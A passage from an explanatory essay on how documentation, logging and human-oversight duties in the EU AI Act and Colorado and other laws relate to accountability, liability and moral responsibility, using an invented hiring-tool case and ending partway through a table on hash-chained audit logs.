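# Audit trails, documentation duties and human oversight in AI law, and what they leave unsaid about moral responsibility

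## What accountability, liability and moral responsibility mean

Employers, banks and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them decide whom to hire, who gets a loan and who qualifies for a benefit. When such a decision harms someone, it can be hard to find a person who will answer for it. Lawmakers have responded with three kinds of duty. Developers must document how they built and tested their AI systems and what the systems' limits are. The systems must automatically keep logs, which are time-stamped records of events that occur while they run. People must oversee the systems or review their output.

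The aim of these duties is usually called accountability. In everyday speech, the word also covers paying compensation and deserving blame, but any one of the three can apply to a person or company without the others.

### A rejected job application

An invented case helps to distinguish accountability, liability and moral responsibility. An employer receives 1,000 applications for a post and uses a software tool it has bought to score each one. One applicant is qualified but spent some time out of paid work. The tool misreads this career break and gives her a low score. The employer's recruiter sees the score and rejects her.

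The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has terms for most of the parties. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Here that is the company that made and sold the tool. A deployer, here the employer, uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. The recruiter is the overseer, whom the employer has assigned to watch the tool and intervene when needed. The applicant is the affected person. An employer that commissioned its own scoring tool and put it into service under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

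The case leaves open whether the recruiter read the whole application or only the score, and whether anyone told him that the tool handles career breaks badly. The legal and moral questions both depend on such details, though in different ways.

### Accountability and liability

Writers on algorithms often borrow a definition of accountability from the study of European government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted to establish whether EU institutions were accountable to anyone, but found the word too vague because people used it for openness, efficiency, fairness and good government in general. He defined it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

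This usually happens in three stages. In the hiring case, a regulator first requires the employer to hand over its recruitment records. It then questions the employer about them, perhaps asking why nobody checked the low scores. Finally, it reaches a view and may impose a fine. The regulator counts as a forum on this definition even though it never delegated the hiring to the employer. A forum can be a superior who delegated a task, but it can also be a court or a professional association.

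Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of punishment, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks that without some possible sanction an actor is merely volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences", because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without being able to punish anyone, and bad publicity can end a career without any formal penalty. The forum may also depend on another body to act, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

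On this account, transparency alone is not enough for accountability. If the provider publishes a description of its scoring tool on its website, everyone can read it, but the provider does not have to answer to anyone in particular. Consulting applicants or trade unions before buying the tool is not accountability either, because accountability concerns past conduct. A technical file or a log therefore supplies material for the first stage. The other two stages depend on who may read the material, what they may ask and what they can do about the answers.

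Bovens points out that French, German, Spanish and Dutch, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility". EU legislation has equal force in every official language, so fine distinctions in the English text may not carry over into the others.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer punishment for harm. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from accountability, in which a party steps forward to answer rather than to compensate. Courts often base liability on fault, but under strict liability a victim can recover compensation without showing that anyone behaved badly. If the provider were strictly liable for errors of this kind, the applicant could collect money even if the provider had tested its tool with great care. She might still never learn why she got a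 low score, because a payment does not have to come with an explanation. Conversely, a regulator might question the employer for months and fine it, and the applicant would still have no claim to the money.

Blame and accountability overlap, but they are not the same. Cooper and colleagues argue that someone who is to blame for a harm should almost always be among those who answer for it. Institutions also require answers from people who did nothing wrong, because those people have the money, hold the relevant office or are in the best position to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that discussions of computing often conflate responsibility with liability, and that asking only who must pay leaves out much of what people want from responsibility.

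### The two conditions of moral responsibility

Someone is morally responsible for something if it is fitting to praise them, blame them or demand reasons from them because of what they did or failed to do. The phrase can also refer to an obligation. "The employer has a moral responsibility to treat applicants fairly" says what the employer ought to do, and leaves open whether the employer is to blame for anything. Moral responsibility for a harm is also different from causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that he is to blame for it. Similarly, the recruiter plainly caused the applicant's rejection, but that does not settle whether he deserves blame for it.

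Philosophers usually set two conditions: the person must have had enough control over the action, and must have known enough about it.

On one long-standing view, control means that the person could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with an example. Black wants Jones to perform an action and will interfere with his thinking if he shows signs of deciding against it. Jones performs it on his own, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics dispute whether such examples close off every alternative. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza accept the examples and conclude that a responsible person needs only guidance control, which means that the action must come from a process of the person's own that responds to reasons.

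Suppose the employer's software would have blocked the recruiter from advancing any low-scoring applicant. If control requires a real alternative, he had none, and that seems to excuse him. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, it matters how he came to reject the applicant. If he read her application and turned her down for his own reasons, he may be responsible even though the software would have stopped him from advancing her. If he would have rejected every low-scoring applicant, whatever the application contained, it is less clear that he guided this decision at all.

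*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four things of which a person may need to be aware to meet the knowledge condition: the action itself, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives to it. In one example, John presses a button on the wall of a gym, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John knows that he is pressing a button, but he does not know that he is starting the treadmill with Mary on it, which is the relevant description of his action.

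The recruiter is in a similar position. He knows that he is rejecting an applicant and that she will lose her chance at the job. He probably knows that he could put her through to the next round. But he may not know that he is rejecting a qualified person because of a software error.

Ignorance does not always excuse people, because they can be to blame for it. John might have thrown away the gym's booklet about the equipment without reading it, and the recruiter might have done the same with the tool's instructions for use. Most philosophers accept that ignorance is not a full excuse when a person is at fault for it, but they disagree sharply about when a person is at fault.

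Michael Zimmerman and others argue that such fault is rare. If blame requires awareness, John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he realised at the time that this was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If he did not realise it, he is to blame only if some earlier failure explains why, and the same test applies to that failure. Blame must therefore trace back to an act that someone knew to be wrong while doing it. Defenders of the argument accept that many ordinary wrongdoers would escape blame.

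Their opponents say the argument requires too much conscious thought. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds the infant the wrong food seems blameworthy. And if only conscious awareness counted, people could escape blame by avoiding the thought that they might be doing wrong. Some philosophers therefore ask what a person could reasonably have foreseen. If they are right, the fact that the recruiter had the instructions and could have read them counts heavily against him. On Zimmerman's view, one would also have to know what the recruiter was thinking when he put them aside.

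### Attributability, answerability and accountability

In 1996, Gary Watson distinguished two forms of moral responsibility, attributability and accountability. Conduct is attributable to a person when it expresses that person's own values. Holding someone accountable, in Watson's sense, also involves making demands on that person and responding adversely when he or she fails to meet them, which raises questions of fairness. Someone may act on cruel values that are truly his own, but have grown up in conditions that made it very hard to acquire better ones. Watson allows that this could be a reason to moderate the blame, though the cruelty is still attributable to him.

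Watson and Bovens both treat accountability as a relation between parties, but Watson's kind doesn't require a regulator, court or other forum with formal powers. One friend can hold another accountable in this sense. "Moral accountability" is a convenient name for it.

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third form. In his scheme, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability the judgements on which the person acted, and moral accountability how much regard the person showed for others. Each suggests a different question about the recruiter: whether the rejection reveals a settled contempt for people who take time out to raise children, what he thought counted against this applicant, and whether he gave her application the attention he owed her. A conscientious recruiter who made a poor judgement might have to answer the second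 question without deserving any resentment.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability: In Defense of a Unified Account*, replied that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, blaming someone always involves demanding a justification, which makes sense only for things that reflect the person's judgement about reasons. People cannot justify their height, for example, so they are not responsible for it. Shoemaker had offered counterexamples, such as a mother who cannot stop caring about her son although he is a serial killer and she judges him worthless. He argued that her love reflects on who she is but rests on no judgement she could be asked to defend. Smith suspects that it does rest on reasons, in the history mother and son share, but admits that she sees no rational way to settle their disagreement about such cases.

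Her account makes people answerable for much of what they fail to notice and for many things they unintentionally leave undone, since these too tend to reflect what they consider important. A recruiter who never opened the application would have to justify treating the score as enough, even if he said that he had made no judgement about the applicant.

### Many hands

Many people besides the recruiter contributed to the rejection. Someone chose the provider's training data, and others designed the tool, tested it and wrote its instructions. Managers at the employer bought it and decided how recruiters should use the scores. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible.

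Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, rejects two familiar ways around the problem. The first is to let the person at the top take responsibility. He observes that political leaders who do so typically suffer little, and that the gesture tends to end the search for anyone else responsible. The second is to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson does not object to fining organisations, but if nobody looks any further, either every member is equally to blame or every member is excused, whatever each of them did.

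He thinks investigators can find responsible individuals more often than people suppose, provided they describe the failure narrowly enough. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but somebody failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. He also thinks executives should not escape responsibility just because they could not foresee a particular mistake by a particular subordinate, since some kinds of mistake are so common in organisations that any competent manager should expect them. Applied to hiring, this suggests asking who approved the tool without checking how it treats gaps in employment, because investigators are much more likely to be able to answer that than "who caused the unfair rejection?"

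Even after investigators have given each person a fair share of the blame, the total can fall short of the harm. If many employers use the same hiring tool, it may keep many people with career breaks out of work, although no single engineer or recruiter did anything on that scale. Some philosophers think AI can cause harms for which nobody at all is morally responsible, which they call responsibility gaps.

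Thompson proposes a forward-looking remedy in which an organisation appoints particular people to monitor its structure and correct the defects, so that if things go wrong again it will be clear who failed. He criticises the official commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 for reporting that information "was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it, which gave reformers little idea which jobs to redesign.

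AI law also assigns named people to oversight, but they only partly resemble Thompson's overseers, who watch over the organisation and can change it or press for changes. He insists that they need independence and information. The recruiter in the hiring case watches individual scores as they arrive, and may have no say over which tool the employer buys or how many applications he must get through in a day. If he is the only named overseer, investigators can identify who was assigned to oversight, but the employer has not given anyone the power that Thompson had in mind.

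### Four barriers to accountability in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were weakening accountability in society. She identified four barriers to it: many hands, the habit of treating software faults as inevitable "bugs", the habit of blaming the computer, and an industry that claimed ownership of its software while refusing liability for it. She returned to the subject with three co-authors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which examines how the barriers have changed now that many systems learn from data.

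Machine learning has increased the number of people who contribute to a system. Developers rarely build a model from scratch, and often adapt a general-purpose model that a large company has trained to a use the company may never have considered. If the hiring tool handles career breaks badly, the fault could lie in the original model, in the provider's own data or in how the provider defined a "good" candidate. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such faults as a solvable technical problem, and they recommend audits at each stage of development instead of only at the end.

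Bugs are a better excuse now than in 1996, when a programmer who called an error inevitable was often just avoiding blame. A system that learns from data will make some errors however well people build it. The paper imagines a tool that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy, as its developers promised. The developers can call every missed cancer an expected error. A hiring tool with the same accuracy would misjudge about 60 of the 1,000 applicants, and the provider could give each of them the same answer. But people decided that 94 per cent was good enough and what should happen to the applicants the tool misjudged, and those applicants can reasonably ask them to defend those decisions.

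Blaming the computer is a similar excuse, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death but intended nothing. The newer paper extends the point to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", which directs attention to the software and away from those who make, own and run it. A developer can also call an error a bug or say that the system is performing as specified, and use one excuse when the other fails.

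The fourth barrier concerns the terms on which companies sell software. Providers have refused to let independent auditors examine their systems, citing trade secrets, and have used their terms of service to disclaim liability. Some shift the blame to the user. Farrag and Saber (2026) found a recent example in *Where Accountability Lives*, which compares the contracts and product documentation of AI tools that write software. The terms of one tool, Cursor, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that can evaluate them itself and record the result as an approval.

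These problems can be addressed. Cooper and colleagues point to unfair discrimination, which computer scientists could have dismissed as an unavoidable property of the data. Many of them instead built methods to correct it. When many people contribute to a harm, the paper favours strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent it, so that the victim does not bear the cost while others argue about fault. Strict liability would help the applicant get compensation, but it would not establish who, if anyone, had wronged her.

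### The main laws and their dates

The AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices. High-risk systems are subject to the full set of duties on documentation, logs and human oversight. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject to transparency duties, and most of the rest are subject to few duties or none. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the broadly capable models that other companies build their products on.

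A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The hiring tool belongs to this second group, since Annex III includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for both groups through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for the product group start on 2 August 2028. A system put on the market before its start date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. The provider in the hiring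 case therefore has an incentive to launch early. If a private employer is still using an unmodified 2026 version of the tool in 2029, the applicant may find that the high-risk duties never applied to the tool.

Other laws also reach automated decisions about people:

| Law | Relevance to the hiring case | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Documentation, logs and human oversight for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
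| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Limits on significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing | In application since 25 May 2018 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Duties for developers and deployers of tools used in important decisions about people | 1 January 2027 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decision-making | Duties for businesses that use such technology in significant decisions, including hiring | 1 January 2027 |
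| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Duties for "high-impact" AI, including human oversight | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | A right to an explanation of significant automated decisions, and to refuse those made solely by automated means | In force since 1 November 2021 |

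## Documents a provider must write

Under the AI Act, most of a provider's paperwork comes before the first sale. The company developing the hiring tool would begin by listing what could go wrong. It would compile a technical file for regulators while designing and testing the tool, and write instructions for the employers that buy it. Finally, it would sign a declaration that the tool complies with the Act. The July 2026 amendment kept this sequence but eased some of the work for smaller companies.

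### Risk management and the technical file

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a process that the provider runs and records throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate how likely and severe they are, both when customers use the AI system as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. After launch, it must also consider risks found in data from actual use.

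The provider must then remove or reduce the risks it has found by changing the design, where technically feasible. It must add controls for risks that it cannot remove, and give deployers the information they need to handle the system safely. Article 9 requires the risk that remains to be acceptable, but it sets no figure and names nobody else to judge, so the provider decides in the first instance. The provider also chooses the tests, but it must set its metrics and thresholds beforehand. Otherwise, it could choose a pass mark that its tool had already reached.

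Article 11 requires the provider to complete technical documentation before putting the system on the market and then keep it up to date. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products before sale. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, what it optimises for and what its designers assumed about the people it would assess. The provider must explain where the training data came from and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned them. A provider that used another company's pre-trained model must also describe how it integrated or modified that model.

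Annex IV also requires accuracy figures, overall and for the particular groups the system is meant to assess, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Those signatures could help with the problem of many hands. If the hiring tool's test report showed poor results for people with career breaks, an investigator could find out who had accepted it.

Smaller firms may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the European Commission must produce. The original Act offered this to small and medium-sized enterprises. As Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows, the amendment extends it to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but are not yet large. Notified bodies must accept the form. A firm using it must still cover every item but can write less about each. Requiring every item seems right for hiring tools, because a start-up with ten employees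 can sell software that scores as many applicants as a large company's product.

### Instructions, internal policies and the declaration

The employer gets a separate document, the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or put people's rights at risk. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, where applicable, help the deployer interpret the output. They have to give accuracy for particular groups only "when appropriate". A regulator can therefore expect the technical file to break down accuracy by group, but the employer may never see those figures.

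Article 17 requires a provider to have written policies on matters such as design, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. It also requires what the Act calls an accountability framework, which sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for each of these matters. This resembles Thompson's proposal that organisations decide in advance who will look for defects and correct them. But Article 17 lets the provider decide how to divide up the work, so a provider could make someone responsible for complaints without giving that person the power to stop sales. The amended text adjusts how elaborate these arrangements must be to the provider's size, particularly for small firms and small mid-caps, without lowering the level of protection required.

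Before launch, the provider must put the system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits, carry out this check themselves. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised European standards, in which case it may choose to do the check itself. AI in regulated products generally goes through the existing procedure for that product, which for many medical devices also involves an outside assessor.

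The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity. Under Article 47, the provider assumes responsibility for the system's compliance by drawing up this declaration. The regulator therefore knows which company to hold responsible if the hiring tool does not comply with the Act. But the declaration does not mean that the company accepts blame for the applicant's rejection or agrees to compensate her.

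Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration for ten years after the system goes on the market. EU countries must make arrangements to keep these documents available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. The ten-year period is not extended if people keep using the system, so if a provider launched a tool in 2028 and an employer used it to reject someone in 2039, the provider might already have thrown the documents away.

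### What the hiring tool's file should say about career breaks

Suppose the provider tests its tool on 2,000 old applications from people whom experienced recruiters considered qualified. Of these applicants, 200 had spent at least a year out of paid work. The tool gives low scores to 30 of the 200, or 15 per cent, and to 90 of the other 1,800, or 5 per cent. Its overall error rate is 6 per cent, so the provider could truthfully advertise that it scores 94 per cent of qualified applicants correctly. An employer who saw only that figure would have no reason to worry about how the tool treats career breaks.

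The words "when appropriate" might seem to let the provider leave the breakdown out of its instructions. But Article 13 also requires any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, without that qualification. A provider with these results knows that a career break is one. Its documents should contain something like this:

| Document | Entry on career breaks |
|---|---|
| Risk management file | The tool may give low scores to qualified people who have taken a career break. Women take more of these breaks than men, so the error may also discriminate against women. The entry gives the largest difference in error rates that the provider decided to allow before testing, the changes it made after seeing the results, and its reasons for accepting any difference that remains. |
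| Technical documentation | Error rates of 15 per cent for 200 applicants with a break of at least a year and 5 per cent for 1,800 others; the number of people with breaks in the training data; the likely cause of the error; the date of the test and the signatures of those responsible. |
| Instructions for use | The tool gives low scores to about 15 per cent of qualified applicants who have spent a year or more out of paid work, and to about 5 per cent of others. Do not reject these applicants because of the score. Identify them from the application form, not from the tool's summary, and read the whole application. |
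| Quality management documents | The name of the manager who reviews complaints about career breaks and can suspend sales if the error rate turns out to be higher than in the tests. |

The likely cause may be the hardest entry to write. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical screening tool into stages. The tool extracts jobs, dates and skills from each CV, turns them into numbers, compares these with the job description to produce a score, and ranks the applicants. Our applicant's low score could come from the extraction stage, if the software treats her break as missing data, or from the scoring stage, if the model has learned to give higher scores to people with continuous employment. Correcting how the tool reads dates would fix only the first problem.

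Punzi and colleagues, some of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, wrote questions to help providers check their tools against Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV. They concentrated on tools built on another company's general-purpose model because these are the hardest to document. The hiring tool's provider must show that the finished product complies, but the model's developer may keep its methods secret. Even when the model is open, its workings may be too complicated to interpret. Without this information, the employer may struggle to oversee the tool, which ultimately becomes a problem for applicants.

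Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give, so that the provider can comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If someone else turns a company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the company must hand over documentation and disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless the company has clearly specified that nobody should put the system to high-risk use.

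Even without the supplier's help, the provider can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a career break and compare the scores. This would reveal the error, though perhaps not why the model makes it. A provider that blamed its supplier for the gap in its file would still need to explain why it had not run this simple test.

### Colorado's documents for deployers

From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers of tools used in important decisions to give documents directly to each deployer. These must state the tool's intended uses, its known harmful or inappropriate uses and its known limitations, and describe the categories of training data as far as the developer knows them. They must also include instructions for use, monitoring and human review, and the information the deployer needs to explain an unfavourable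 decision to the person affected. Developers must notify deployers of significant updates within a reasonable time.

Colorado's list is shorter than the EU's. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments in its earlier AI act. A developer must disclose the limitations it knows about, but the documentation section does not require it to search for others, as Article 9 does in the EU. If the provider never tested its tool on people with career breaks, it could give a Colorado employer an honest list of known limitations that did not mention career breaks. In the EU, it would have to explain why this risk was not reasonably foreseeable.

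In Colorado, an employer that developed a scoring tool purely for internal use would not be a developer and would owe nobody these documents, whereas the AI Act would require it to write the full set. Colorado developers need to keep records for only three years after creating them, so a developer could discard superseded versions while employers were still facing complaints about those versions.

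The state's attorney general had to fill in some of the details. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* proposed a rule for a "midstream developer", a company that builds another firm's decision-making technology into its own product. Such a company would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them all on. The draft gave the example of a business that builds and sells an application based on other companies' large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

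However, there may be no documents to pass on, because under the statute a company that makes a component is not a developer if someone integrates it into a covered tool without the company's actual knowledge. The maker of a general-purpose language model could often be in that position. The draft partly recognised this difficulty, since its example required the application's seller to obtain the documents only "to the extent possible".

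Trade secrets are the other obvious gap. The statute lets developers protect them, but a developer that withholds information the deployer needs for its explanations must tell the deployer that it has done so. The August draft would have gone further by letting developers withhold only trade secrets and information that the law protects from disclosure. Developers would have had to cite their legal authority for withholding it and meet the documentation duty without revealing the secret. Under that draft, the hiring tool's provider could have concealed its scoring formula but would still have had to disclose that the tool underrates people with career breaks.

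The final wording may differ. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and Crenshaw (2026) responded to it for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The recruitment writer Matt Staney reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November.

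### Model documentation in US banks

American banks have faced similar expectations for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another federal bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risks of relying on quantitative models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The guidance applied to banks that used such models, whether they had built or bought them. A bank's documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and what its assumptions and limits were.

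The guidance also called for "effective challenge", in which people who did not develop the model read these documents critically and look for the model's weaknesses. They need the expertise to find them, incentives to speak up and enough influence to get the model changed. If a vendor would not reveal how its product worked, the bank was still supposed to validate the product, relying more on tests of its output.

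An employer that followed this approach would run its own past applications through the hiring tool before using it, and let someone outside the recruitment department decide whether the results were good enough. The AI Act does not require private employers to do this. They have to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the tool, but they can initially rely on the provider's account of its accuracy.

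The Federal Reserve has since replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which reportedly excludes generative AI and AI agents. If so, the new guidance would still apply to a conventional credit-scoring model, but not to a large language model used to assess the same borrowers. Banks would have to decide for themselves how much of the older guidance to apply to the excluded systems, which are harder to document.

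### From documentation to accountability

Documentation can make providers and deployers accountable only if four conditions hold, each of which can fail separately: the file exists, it is true, the deployer reads it, and the deployer can act on it.

The AI Act's documentation duty for hiring tools does not start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how many providers will write the required files. Voluntary documentation gives some indication of what companies do without a legal duty. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examines the descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and were much less likely to complete the sections on limitations and evaluation, which an employer would most need.

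The largest AI companies also leave a lot out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same firms had become so much more secretive. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which suggests that extensive disclosure is possible despite commercial secrecy. Companies disclosed particularly little about their training data, information a provider might need to find out why its hiring tool prefers continuous employment.

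These studies measure whether developers disclosed something, which is easier to establish than whether it was true. The provider of a hiring tool chooses its own tests, judges the remaining risk and assesses its own compliance before any outsider has to look at the file. It also has a reason to be vague, since a clear record that it knew about the career-break error would make it hard to plead ignorance later. But the Act requires correct instructions, and an authority can demand the evidence behind them. How strongly this encourages a provider to be careful depends on how often it expects authorities to make such demands, and so on how often they do.

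Article 26 requires deployers to take steps to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to monitor its operation on that basis, so an employer that never read them would struggle to comply. But the person who reads them may be a lawyer or a purchasing manager. The recruiter could use the scores for months without learning of the warning about career breaks, unless the employer included it in his training or displayed it next to the score. The technical file would not help him either, because the provider writes it for regulators and has no general duty to show it to customers.

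Suppose the warning does reach the recruiter. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants have taken a long break and he needs five minutes to read each of their applications, he has a little over eight hours of extra work. An employer can schedule that time in advance, but a recruiter with a target of several hundred applications a day cannot simply add it to his work. He also has to find those 100 people, and he cannot rely on the tool for this if it misreads their dates. The employer could ask about career breaks on the application form, or the provider could change the software, but the recruiter can probably do neither.

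Employers can also depend on information held by companies several steps removed from them. Colorado's October draft presumed that deployers know where their vendors obtained personal data, including data from earlier suppliers. Crenshaw objected that employers and others with complicated supply chains may be unable to trace it. He was making a business group's case for a lighter duty, but his point is also a reason not to rely on deployers to fill gaps in the provider's documents.

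An employer that reads the warning and acts on it will treat applicants better. If a regulator later calls the provider and the employer to account, the documents are most useful as evidence of what each company knew and when. But they were written before this applicant applied, and they describe how the tool performs across many applicants. A regulator would need records from the day of her rejection to learn what score she received and what the recruiter did with it.

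## Logs and audit trails

Even a log made on the day an applicant is rejected may cover only part of the decision. A screening tool might log her score, while the employer's recruitment software holds the recruiter's response to it. An audit trail links these records so that someone can reconstruct the decision later.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use.

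These purposes all concern how the system behaves over time. A provider might serve them by logging scores, errors and software updates. An investigator could then learn that our applicant scored 38 out of 100, but not what lowered her score.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. An investigator could learn from these logs who confirmed a match, but not how carefully that person checked it.

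There is no such list for hiring tools, so the provider decides which events are relevant. If it does not log the employment dates that the tool extracts from each CV, it may be impossible to tell later whether the tool misread the applicant's career break.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. Financial firms must keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that those records were not designed for tracing the cause of an AI system's output.

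A provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, much longer than the six-month minimum for logs. Suppose the recruiter rejects our applicant in January 2028, and in August she hears that the tool underrates people with career breaks. The employer may have deleted the log in July. The technical file could still show that the tool tended to make this error, but perhaps nobody could show that it did so in her case. A regulator might argue that the "appropriate" period for keeping a hiring tool's logs is as long as applicants can bring discrimination claims, but the Act does not settle this.

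The provider and the employer each have to keep only the logs under their own control. If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider may have the scores and the employer only a record of the recruiter's clicks. An authority can demand the provider's logs, but neither company has to combine both sets of logs into a full account of the decision.

As Mahale notes, the Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions has applied since 2 August 2026, but its logging duties for hiring tools start on 2 December 2027. This creates another gap, because for sixteen months an employer may owe an applicant an explanation before the Act requires anyone to keep the logs that could support it.

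### The draft logging standard

Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the missing detail. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Many providers will therefore have little reason to log more than the standard requires.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is preparing a standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, titled *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft was open for comment from 28 May to 20 August 2026. Publication is forecast for 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duties begin. A related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

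The European draft interprets traceability under Article 12 rather narrowly. The logs must contain enough information for an authority or the provider to check that the system matched the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The hiring tool could pass this check and still misjudge our applicant, because it was the version the provider had tested and the employer used it as intended, to screen job applications.

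The provider also determines how much traceability its system needs, based on the hazards it has identified. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This requirement could help our applicant much more than the six-month minimum, but only if the provider considers a lost job opportunity irreversible.

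Mahale found that the European Commission's instructions to the standards bodies contain only 32 words on what the logging standard should cover. The Commission requires the standard to cover everything in Article 12, which leaves most of the content open. The bodies can still add detail, and the draft standard includes sections on choosing which events to log and on protecting the logs.

### Tamper-evident logs

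An employer that expects a complaint has a reason to alter its logs. One way to expose later changes is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same one. The system calculates each new fingerprint from the latest entry and the fingerprint before it:

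hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and the chain begins with an agreed starting value, h₀. The table shows three entries about our applicant, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after a change to e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| e₁: at 10:02:11 the tool gives application 417 a score of 38 | h₁ = 7c1e | 7c1e |
| e₂: at 10:14:30 the recruiter's screen displays the score and a recommendation to reject | h₂ = b905 | e8f3 |
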